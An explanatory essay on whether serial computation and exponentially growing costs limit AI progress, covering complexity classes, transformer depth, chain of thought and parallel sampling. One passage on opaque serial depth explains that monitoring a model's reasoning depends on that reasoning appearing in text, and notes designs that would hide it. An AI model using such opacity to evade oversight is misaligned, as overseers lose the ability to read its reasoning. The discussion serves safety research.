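# Is AI progress limited by serial algorithms and by tasks that need exponential resources?

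## The two claims and the terms they use

Modern artificial intelligence depends on very large amounts of computing power. A company that wants a better language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text by training on a huge amount of it) usually makes the model bigger, feeds it more data and buys more chips. Much of the progress since the early 2010s came this way, and many forecasters assume that more chips will keep producing better systems. According to two arguments from computer science, the extra chips will bring much less improvement than these forecasters assume.

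The serial claim is about steps that must run in order because each needs the result of the one before. Adding chips does not let a later step start early. So if the algorithms that matter for AI consist largely of such steps, then beyond some point more hardware will not make them finish sooner.

The exponential claim is that each fixed increase in difficulty multiplies the cost by the same factor. If the factor is ten, a company that paid a million dollars for one level of difficulty pays ten million for the next and a hundred million for the one after. This would limit the level that a given budget can reach, whereas the serial claim is about a limit on speed.

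### Who makes the claims

The exponential claim began as an answer to the idea of a singularity, in which a machine able to improve itself rapidly becomes far more intelligent than humans. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), objected that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), listed computational complexity among several obstacles to runaway growth. The engineer Adrian Bowyer (2017) guessed that general intelligence is exponentially hard. Ed Felten, writing in 2018 for CITP, Princeton University's technology-policy centre, pointed to chess, where exponentially growing inputs had produced only a steady rise in ratings. By 2025 the claim was aimed instead at the hope that scale alone would keep AI advancing. The philosopher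 Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), argued that the industry's scaling results show very poor returns on compute, and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), argued that linear progress needs exponential resources. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give the fullest statement of the serial claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), arguing that parallel hardware alone is insufficient for many important tasks. The fullest reply to the exponential claim is the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues that complexity theory sets hardly any practical limit on what an AI can do.

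Few of the critics on this list think more computing power will do little for AI. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that there would be an intelligence explosion. Liu and colleagues want different models and faster processors. Dettmers comes closest to dismissing more computing power, since he expected scaling to keep working for only one or two more years. An argument against an intelligence explosion can be sound even if AI progresses rapidly for decades.

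### Work, depth and latency

A processor is a device that carries out arithmetic and logical operations. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that each contain thousands of small arithmetic units operating at the same time. Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ord, writing for Forethought, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

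That number measures the *work* of a computation, the total of all its operations. It doesn't measure the *depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time to a running total takes 999 additions in a chain of 999. Five hundred people could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The work is still 999 additions, but the depth is ten.

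So depth is a property of a method, and a cleverer method may have less of it. The serial claim holds only if no method of reasonable size is much shallower than today's. Showing this is far harder than showing that today's method is a long chain of steps.

With *p* processors, a computation of work *W* and depth *D* takes at least *W*/*p* steps, because the processors must split *W* operations between them. It also takes at least *D* steps, because extra processors do not shorten the longest chain of dependent operations. A sensible schedule takes at most about *W*/*p* + *D* steps. If *W* is a million and *D* is a thousand, ten processors need about 100,000 steps, a thousand processors need between 1,000 and 2,000, and a million processors still need at least 1,000.

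Liu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones. They offer this as an illustration, and it isn't literally true of Sudoku, because a real solver could test many guesses in parallel by doing extra work. They object that AI research usually reports compute as a single count of FLOP, which does not distinguish between the two cases.

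*Latency* is the delay before one step's result is available to the next step in a chain. Depth multiplied by latency gives the shortest possible running time. A chain of a million steps takes one second if each step takes a microsecond, and nearly three hours if each takes ten milliseconds. Much of the delay comes from moving data. Dettmers gives the example of a processor's caches, its small built-in stores of memory. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but respond more slowly because they are farther from the part that calculates. Memory latency also slows a language model when it answers a question, and adding more chips does not fix this. New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson* reports that memory latency limits a GPT-like model more than the speed of its arithmetic does.

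Language models combine parallel and serial computation. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it passes the text so far through a series of calculation stages called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Within a layer, a vast number of multiplications happen at the same time.

Training is the phase in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Because the training text already exists, the model can make predictions for every position in a passage at once, but each adjustment starts from the result of the last. Inference is the use of the finished model. During inference, the model has to produce the text itself, and each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a long answer requires many steps in sequence.

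The standard score for a model's predictions is the loss, their average error on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Scaling laws, which often come up in arguments about the exponential claim, are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its inputs. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* lists those inputs as training data, parameters and compute.

### How fast costs grow

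Computer scientists describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, *n*, which might be the number of cities on a delivery route or atoms in a molecule.

| Cost | *n* = 10 | *n* = 20 | *n* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (linear) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| *n*² (polynomial) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2ⁿ (exponential) | about a thousand | about a million | about a trillion |

The resources a task needs grow polynomially if they grow no faster than some fixed power of the task's size, *n*. If they grow as *n*², doubling *n* always multiplies them by four. If they grow as 2ⁿ, doubling *n* from 10 to 20 multiplies them by about a thousand, and doubling it from 20 to 40 multiplies them by about a million. Someone who can handle at most *n* = 40 and then gets a thousand times more computing power can reach 40,000 if the computation needed grows linearly, about 1,265 if it grows as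 *n*², and about 50 if it grows as 2ⁿ.

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so multiplying one by a constant multiplies the other by a constant. The *n*² row is an example, but the exponent can be any number, including a fraction. Ord reads one well-known scaling law as a power law in which compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy. He concedes that this is polynomial but doubts that anyone would call it tractable. His doubt is reasonable, because *n*²⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ in every column of the table, and the exponential overtakes it only at about *n* = 144.

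Logarithmic growth is exponential growth with the axes swapped. The output gains a fixed amount each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor, as *n* does in the bottom row when the budget grows a thousandfold.

Needing exponential resources and being serial are separate properties, and a task can have one without the other. Suppose a lock has 40 switches and there is no clue to the right setting. There are about a trillion settings to try, and each further switch doubles the number, so the work grows exponentially with the number of switches. But no trial depends on any other, so a million processors could try them all about a million times faster than one, using roughly the same total processor-hours. Now suppose a program applies a rule that scrambles a number, then applies it again to the result, for a million rounds. The work grows only linearly with the number of rounds and an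 ordinary laptop can do it, but if the rule allows no shortcut, adding processors won't make it faster.

A faster chip helps more with the scrambling program than with the lock. If each step takes a tenth of the time, the program can run ten times as many rounds in an hour, but a lock that can be opened in an hour can have only about three more switches.

Liu and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their hypothesis applies most directly to problems that need polynomial computation, and they write that exponential computation dominates beyond those. The two claims overlap because a designer can often make a neural network shallower by making it exponentially wider, so avoiding a long chain of serial steps can require exponential resources.

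### Three things called "exponential"

People on every side of this dispute use the word "exponential", and they use it for at least three different relations.

In the strict sense, "exponential" means that the resources needed multiply each time the problem grows by a fixed amount, as in the lock example. This growth is a mathematical property of a problem or a method, so no amount of investment changes it. Theorists suspect that many famous puzzles have this property, at least in their hardest instances.

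In discussions of the AI industry, "exponential" more often describes inputs that grow by a constant factor each year. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that compute rose about fourfold a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that computing power in those fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990, and that computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement. This kind of growth comes from spending and manufacturing, so it can stop in any year when money or electricity runs short.

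Returns are logarithmic when each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a chart showing accuracy in a mathematics contest rising smoothly with compute, on an axis where each equal step multiplies the amount of compute. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord stated the same relationship in reverse, saying that equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes gains in a test score, and nobody has shown that raising a score by ten points is equivalent to solving a lock with ten more switches.

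If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute produces steady progress. When the score is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, where *C* is compute, and *C* grows by a factor *g* every year, the score rises by *b* log₁₀ *g* every year. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds five points, quadrupling compute every year adds about three points a year. If compute grew by only 40% a year, the score would still rise, but at about a quarter of that pace.

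Dettmers's case rests largely on this mechanism. He argues that improving GPUs cancelled out the exponential requirements of scaling for years but no longer do. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord likewise concludes that such gains can last only for a limited time, because the inputs cannot grow forever, though he allows that new methods of scaling may take over. Both are predictions about chips and budgets, so the evidence that could settle them is economic and industrial, and a theorem about hard problems has little bearing on them.

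Much of the dispute comes from treating one of these relations as if it were another. Bowyer noted that the data for teaching machines had increased exponentially while the machines got only a little smarter, and he took this as a hint of exponential difficulty. But until somebody measures how much smarter the machines got, exponential growth in data over the years is compatible with any relation between data and intelligence. Ord moves from logarithmic returns on a test to the remark that exponential resource use usually marks a problem as intractable, but that rule of thumb is about how resource use grows with problem size. Enthusiasts err in the other direction when they infer that intelligence must improve exponentially because hardware does, and Felten's chess example was a fair answer to them.

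Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 100 Elo points above another is expected to score 64% of the points in games between them. Felten noted in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a new scale that predicts exactly the same results, but on which the straight line of computer progress becomes an exponential curve. He preferred Elo because chess officials divide players into classes that each span the same number of Elo points. A reader objected that only the ranking of players is real and that any number assigned to it is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks do have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

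Bowyer's best-known figure has the same weakness. He wrote that if intelligence is exponentially hard, a machine ten times smarter needs a computer 22,000 times bigger, which is *e*¹⁰, but the factor depends entirely on the unit used to measure intelligence. If the required computer size is *e* to the power of intelligence, the factor is *e*⁹, or about 8,100, when today's machine scores 1, and *e*⁹⁰, a 40-digit number, when it scores 10.

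## Which problems resist parallel computation, and what language models can do with them

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known limit on parallel computing is that the serial part of an ordinary program restricts the gain from adding processors, as the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among *p* processors, the program runs 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*) times as fast as on one. If a job needs 100 hours on one processor, including 5 for serial steps, 1,000 processors cut the other 95 hours to about six minutes. The 5 serial hours remain, so the job runs a little under 20 times as fast. A million processors would save less than six minutes more.

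Amdahl's formula assumes the job stays the same size. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, and that the extra work is often mostly parallel. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 processors makes the parallel part of the job 1,000 times larger while the serial part stays at 5 hours. The machine finishes in 5 + 95 = 100 hours, while a single processor would need 95,005 hours, so the speed-up is now about 950.

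Not every problem grows this way. Halving the spacing of a weather model's three-dimensional grid creates eight times as many points to update and requires about twice as many time steps. The total work grows about sixteenfold, while the chain of sequential steps only doubles. Forecasting twice as many days also doubles the chain, but it adds no work that extra processors could do in parallel.

Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law as a hard upper bound on the speedup from parallelism. That is right for a fixed program, but showing that a task itself is serial requires showing that no program for it parallelizes well.

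### What makes a problem inherently serial

Complexity theorists do this with Boolean circuits. These are networks of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. All gates whose inputs are ready can work at the same time, so the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, measures time. The number of gates measures hardware. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method for solving a problem is a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*.

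A problem is efficiently parallel if some such family solves it with polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth, meaning depth at most a fixed power of log *n*. For a million input bits, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square is 400, so a few hundred rounds would replace a chain of a million steps. Liu and colleagues call this class TC, for "threshold circuits", while most textbooks call it NC. The definition also requires that a simple program can generate the circuit for any *n*. Without that rule, a designer could do years of computation in advance and build the results into the wiring.

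Within TC, the class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. These circuits get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of long numbers are both in TC⁰.

The class P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P but outside TC is inherently serial. Nobody has proved that any such problem exists, but theorists have identified the problems in P that are hardest to parallelise, which they call P-complete.

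The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its description and input values. Suppose the inputs are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Gate 1 computes A AND B, which is 0. Gate 2 computes NOT gate 1, which is 1. Gate 3 computes gate 2 AND C, which is 1. Each step is trivial, but gate 2 has to wait for gate 1's output, and gate 3 for gate 2's. A circuit with a million gates may contain a chain of nearly a million in which each gate depends on the one before.

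The problem is P-complete because one can unroll any polynomial-time computation into a circuit of polynomial size, roughly by drawing a copy of the machine's gates for every tick of its clock, and this translation is easy to do in parallel. A shallow method for evaluating arbitrary circuits would therefore work for every problem in P, and P and TC would be the same class. Nearly all theorists believe the two classes differ. Liu and colleagues assume this, and accept that their division between serial and parallel problems would not hold if they are wrong.

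Serial behaviour can come from very simple rules. Rule 110 starts from a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces a new row below it. Each new cell is 0 if the three cells above it are 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. With a suitable starting row, the pattern can carry out any computation, and predicting a cell many rows down is P-complete.

Liu and colleagues conclude that finding a cell in row *N* requires simulating every row in turn. This is slightly stronger than the theory supports, because the conjecture rules out polylogarithmic depth but not smaller savings. Influence spreads by only one cell per row, so any 24 neighbouring cells determine the middle eight cells eight rows later. A program can therefore jump eight rows at a time using a table with 2²⁴ entries, about 17 million, but each further row in the jump makes the table eight times larger.

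A complete table of answers exchanges depth for width. It solves any problem in a couple of steps, but for *n* input bits it needs 2ⁿ entries. So the conjecture rules out only methods that are both shallow and of reasonable size.

Many tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. For example, a network can find the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) without keeping a running tally. It can combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that log₂ *n* layers are enough for *n* bits.

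In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a chain of *k* lookups in a text, where each lookup gives the position of the next. A transformer can do this with about log *k* layers, because once every position holds the result of one jump, each further layer can double the number of jumps covered. They also proved that recurrent networks, which read a text serially, one token at a time, cannot do this task efficiently.

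### Why one pass through a transformer is shallow

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position in the text information from all earlier positions, handling all positions in parallel, and a small network then processes each position separately. A 96-layer model runs 96 layers whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer text adds work to every layer but hardly any depth.

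*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem. It assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the text's length, which is more generous than the fixed 16 or 32 bits of real models. Under this assumption, constant-depth circuits can reproduce everything a transformer computes in one pass, so one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as theorists believe, no transformer can solve a P-complete problem exactly in one pass for inputs of every size. The paper's examples include checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given string, and whether a set of if–then rules contains a contradiction.

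Engineers can train transformers on thousands of chips because so much of the computation happens at once, but this also makes a single pass shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the "parallelism tradeoff" and conjecture that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. They also mention, without evidence, that the restriction might help a model learn by leaving fewer possible functions to choose from.

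Later work has kept the bound or tightened it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer directly. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits and are rounded after every addition. Under these assumptions, a single pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates and cannot compute the parity of a long string.

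### How a chain of thought adds depth

All of these results are about a single pass. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out, token by token, before its answer. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so that pass can continue the computation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 96-layer model can process an existing text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential layer-steps, but needs 3,145,728 to write a text of that length.

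Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by generating *T* tokens. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To compute that output, attention retrieves the values of the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and a small network combines them. A person could solve the circuit value problem the same way with pencil and paper. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can therefore solve every problem in P.

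A very short chain adds nothing to this theoretical power. If a model writes only log₂ *n* binary tokens, only *n* chains are possible, and a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The content of the tokens also matters. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, models that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than models that answered immediately. Their theory explains this, since a dot carries no intermediate result forward.

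### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Liu and colleagues use these results to argue for more serial computation. They consider four families of problems inherently serial: cellular automata such as Rule 110, the mechanics of many moving bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical questions.

Colliding billiard balls can be arranged to act as logic gates, so predicting exactly where the balls end up is at least as hard as evaluating a circuit. A theorem about decision-making uses an artificial environment in which an agent chooses between two circuits, and its reward depends on how deep in the chosen circuit a gate with output 1 lies. Even estimating that depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. If P-complete problems have no fast parallel algorithms, as is usually conjectured, then no fast parallel method can choose well every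 time.

The case that mathematical questions are serial is weaker. In a school word problem, each quantity follows from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues note that this resembles the circuit value problem for arithmetic, but the resemblance doesn't prove that word problems are serial. The arguments about billiard balls and decisions also show only that each family contains some serial cases. Most billiard tables aren't set up to perform computations, so the argument may not apply to them.

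The hypothesis comes with a classification of network designs.

| Design | Can it run in parallel? | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers) | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes |
| Transformer with a chain of thought | No | Yes |
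| Diffusion model whose network is in TC⁰ | No known way | No |

The table includes state-space models because they look recurrent. They carry a running summary from token to token, but the summary changes linearly, so a program can compute its value at any position without stepping through the earlier ones. In a true recurrent network the summary changes nonlinearly, so the program has to compute every step in order.

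Two of the entries are simplified. A recurrent network with a fixed amount of memory is a finite-state machine, and a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute such a machine's final state. To solve inherently serial problems, the network needs memory that grows with the input. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers fall between transformers and fully serial designs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that these models can represent state tracking, such as following a list of chess moves to the final position. Under a standard conjecture, transformers of fixed depth cannot do this for games of arbitrary length.

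The entry for diffusion models rests on a new theorem. A diffusion model, a common design for generating images, starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of apparently serial steps, each starting from the result of the last. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step is a TC⁰ computation and the model reliably solves a problem, then that problem is in TC⁰, however many steps the model takes.

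The proof uses a known bound on how fast diffusion converges. The error from taking too few steps shrinks roughly as *d*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* is the number of dimensions in which acceptable answers can vary. If *d* stays the same as problems grow, a fixed number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time at every problem size. A fixed number of shallow passes is still a shallow computation, and a majority vote over many runs removes the remaining errors. Intuitively, a network that can steer accurately from noise to the right answer already does most of the computation needed to find it.

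The theorem does not apply if *d* grows with the size of the problem, or if the trained network does poorly at the standard task of estimating which direction leads away from noise. A network trained for some other purpose could in principle carry out any computation over its steps. The proof also shows only that suitable circuits exist, and finding them might take exponential time.

As supporting evidence, Liu and colleagues note that image quality levels off at about 300 steps and that one text model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. These results fit the theorem, but they would also occur if those tasks needed little serial computation.

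### How much a model can compute between two tokens

Constant depth can still be large. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google. It measures opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. The paper's motivation is safety, because people can monitor a model's reasoning more easily if long reasoning has to appear in the text.

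At the maximum text length, the calculated upper bound on the number of operations in sequence is 4,490 for the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The bound for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. The models may effectively use fewer sequential operations than these bounds allow, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and training may have taught the model to use only a small part of the depth.

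The serial limit on a single pass comes from how companies currently build models. They could remove it with other designs, but the models would be somewhat slower and less transparent. With recurrent layers, the hidden depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed that a model feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. If nobody can read those numbers, the hidden depth is multiplied by the number of such steps.

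### Tests on toy tasks

Li and colleagues tested their theory in 2024 by training small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks. The parallel task was adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. The other three were combining a series of shuffles of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder, and the circuit value problem.

The experiment compared three set-ups. In the first, the model learned only from questions and final answers. In the second, it wrote out the intermediate results before answering. In the third, a control, the model had the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not write them down before answering. The control separates the benefit of extra steps from the benefit of extra information during training.

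Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the shuffles mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. On all three supposedly serial tasks, accuracy was higher with a chain of thought than in the control, most clearly in models with few layers. One layer was enough for repeated squaring.

These results show that constant depth was too little, or that training failed to find a shallow method. They are weaker evidence about inherently serial problems, because only one of the problems tested, the circuit value problem, is P-complete. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, so ten of them need only four parallel rounds. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut for suitable numbers, but the experiment used prime numbers as divisors, and a classical theorem provides a shortcut for primes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not exactly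 meet the conditions of the cryptographic assumption.

Transformers also don't always learn the functions they can represent. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, yet transformers struggle to learn them on long inputs unless they can write out steps. Parity is hard to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer, and training rarely finds functions that sensitive.

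Amiri and colleagues also proved a minimum length for the chain of thought, in a simplified model where each attention head reads only one position. For parity, multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. When they trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded if the chain kept every third partial result, but not if it kept far fewer. So a model may need a long chain of thought for a problem that other hardware could solve in a few parallel rounds, and in practice a single pass can do less than the complexity classes suggest.

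### Tests on standard benchmarks

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, examined the question on ordinary tests using three openly available models from 2024: Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and with 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model answered the same questions both directly, within 32 tokens on most tests, and with up to 2,048 tokens to reason. Each test supplied 800 questions, except the programming test HumanEval, which has 164. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with a chain of thought.

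| Test | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

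Written reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had predicted that it would lower MMLU scores, but it didn't. The programming results follow no clear pattern, and the study does not explain the smallest model's large loss.

The mathematics results also depend on the number of steps. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy fell from 54% on one-step problems to 7% on those with seven or more steps, though only 14 problems were that long. With a chain of thought, its accuracy stayed above 91% at every length. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, because when Kurtulush repeated the test with the names and numbers changed, the gains from a chain of thought were still between 60 and 65 points.

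The study describes GSM8K and MATH as P-complete and the other two question sets as TC⁰. Strictly speaking, a finite benchmark has no complexity class, because a table of its answers would solve it at constant depth, so these labels describe hypothetical versions of the tests with infinitely many questions.

The theorems also can't explain why the models failed. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and these models have between 28 and 64 layers. The bound that inspired the study applies to them only when the prompt is longer than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. A better explanation is that the models learned in training to carry out only a few dependent steps in one pass, far fewer than their depth allows.

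The comparison has two other weaknesses. A longer answer increases both depth and total computation, so the design cannot separate their effects. And the models scored so well on MMLU and ARC without reasoning, perhaps because they had seen the questions in training, that there was little room for improvement.

Newer models can do far more without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success without a chain of thought, where length is the time the task takes a human. This was about a twentieth of a second for GPT-3 (2020) and about three minutes for GPT-5.5 (2026), although the uncertainty for GPT-5.5 runs from under one minute to about an hour. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary of the same work, reports that this figure takes about twice as long to double as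 a comparable one for software tasks where models can reason in writing. It attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to its serial depth. Some of the tasks take people hours because there is a lot to read, and a transformer reads in parallel. The times can also be uncertain. In an earlier test on mathematics problems, Redwood Research had a language model estimate how long people would take. Still, the trend suggests that the older models did not fully use the depth available in one pass.

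### Where the serial limit applies

P-completeness describes the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, an engineer who wants the pressure of a gas does not need the position of every molecule. Their decision theorem shows that approximation doesn't always help, so each task has to be examined separately. They also say that more experiments are needed to measure how serial real tasks are.

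The larger problem with the serial claim as an argument about AI is that hardly anyone now uses a model for a single pass. A chain of thought removes the theoretical barrier for every problem in P. A model can also write and run code, so although no transformer can predict a million rows of Rule 110 in one pass, a model can compute them with a short program. Code also runs much faster than a chain of thought. If Gemma 3's largest version wrote 100 tokens a second, it would perform at most about 1.2 million sequential operations per second, while a single core of an ordinary processor runs billions of cycles per second.

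The remaining limit is time. Some long chains of reasoning need the model's judgement at every step, and no short program can replace them. A second data centre would not make such a chain finish sooner. The work would take less time with faster processors, or with a way to replace the long chain with many shorter attempts that run at the same time.

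## Many short attempts against one long chain of reasoning

A company with spare chips can run a model many times on the same question, which researchers call parallel scaling. The attempts differ because models choose their words partly at random. If a program can check the answers, it keeps one that passes. Otherwise, the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. In sequential scaling, the company uses the extra computation for one longer chain of thought, or to have the model revise its answer repeatedly. The claim that serial algorithms limit AI progress would be much weaker if parallel attempts could replace a long chain, because extra chips can always run more attempts.

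### A task of 100 steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each building on the one before, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. An attempt succeeds only if all 100 steps are right, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A success therefore takes about 38,000 attempts on average, or 3.8 million steps. Now suppose a program can check each step and the model redoes any step that fails. Each step then takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 111 tries.

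Without the checks, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. A 200-step task would need about 1.4 billion attempts at the whole task, but only 222 tries at single steps if each step is checked. The extra attempts also save little time. Even if they all ran at once, a 100-step task would take as long as 100 steps, compared with 111 with checking.

Parallel attempts help far more when made at each step. If three copies of the model try every step at once and a program keeps a correct result, all three fail only once in a thousand steps. The task then takes about 100 rounds and 300 tries. Reliability matters just as much. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task in 37% of attempts, so three attempts are usually enough even without intermediate checks.

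When no program can check a step, copies of the model can vote on it. If a step has two possible answers and the copies make independent mistakes, a vote among nine of them is right 99.9% of the time, and the 100-step task succeeds 91% of the time. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes a system that gives every step to several small agents, each of which sees only what that step requires, and accepts the first answer to lead by a set number of votes. The system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disc doubles the number of moves, reasoning models working alone had failed completely with more than about eight discs.

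This task was well suited to voting because somebody had already divided it into tiny steps with clear right answers. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make. The steps still had to run in order, and only the votes within each step ran in parallel.

### A puzzle that defeats short chains

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, looked for a task where one long chain of thought is worth exponentially many short ones. They chose a problem about graphs, or sets of points joined by lines. The graph consists of two identical pieces with no line between them. Given a starting point and two possible end points, the model has to say which end point is in the same piece as the start. The lines are listed in jumbled order, so the model has to trace a route from point to point.

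Their main theorem shows that a transformer can solve every case if its chain of thought may grow polynomially with the size of the graph. If each chain has a fixed length, a majority vote over polynomially many chains does barely better than a coin toss on large graphs. A transformer that writes a fixed number of tokens is, like a single pass, no more powerful than a constant-depth circuit. Running many such circuits in parallel and counting their votes adds only constant depth, so voting doesn't remove the limit. The theorem assumes that constant-depth circuits cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) amount of memory. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

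The theorem doesn't cover chains of intermediate length. To study these, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which a solver learns about the graph only by querying the neighbours of one point at a time. Their graph has *d* stages in a row, each with a short route of length *l* and a long one of length 2*l* that look the same at the start. With slightly more than 2*ld* queries, a solver almost always succeeds when *d* is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5*ld*, it does little better than guessing. The shortest path has length only *ld*, but to finish within that limit the solver would have to pick the short route unusually often. A majority vote over these shorter searches needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with *d*, even though each search is only a little over a quarter shorter. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that real transformers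 obey this simplified model.

Experiments support this for small transformers. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer models on similar graphs that also had dead ends. Some models learned from examples of a full search, including the wrong turns, some from examples of a finished path, and some from examples of the shortest path. With five stages, the models trained on full searches found a valid path every time, those trained on finished paths 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never. The shortest-path models did about as well as choosing at random at every junction, which succeeds once in 48 attempts with three stages and once in 768 with five. At the five-stage rate, a 95% chance of finding the path takes about 2,300 short attempts, and each further stage multiplies that number by four.

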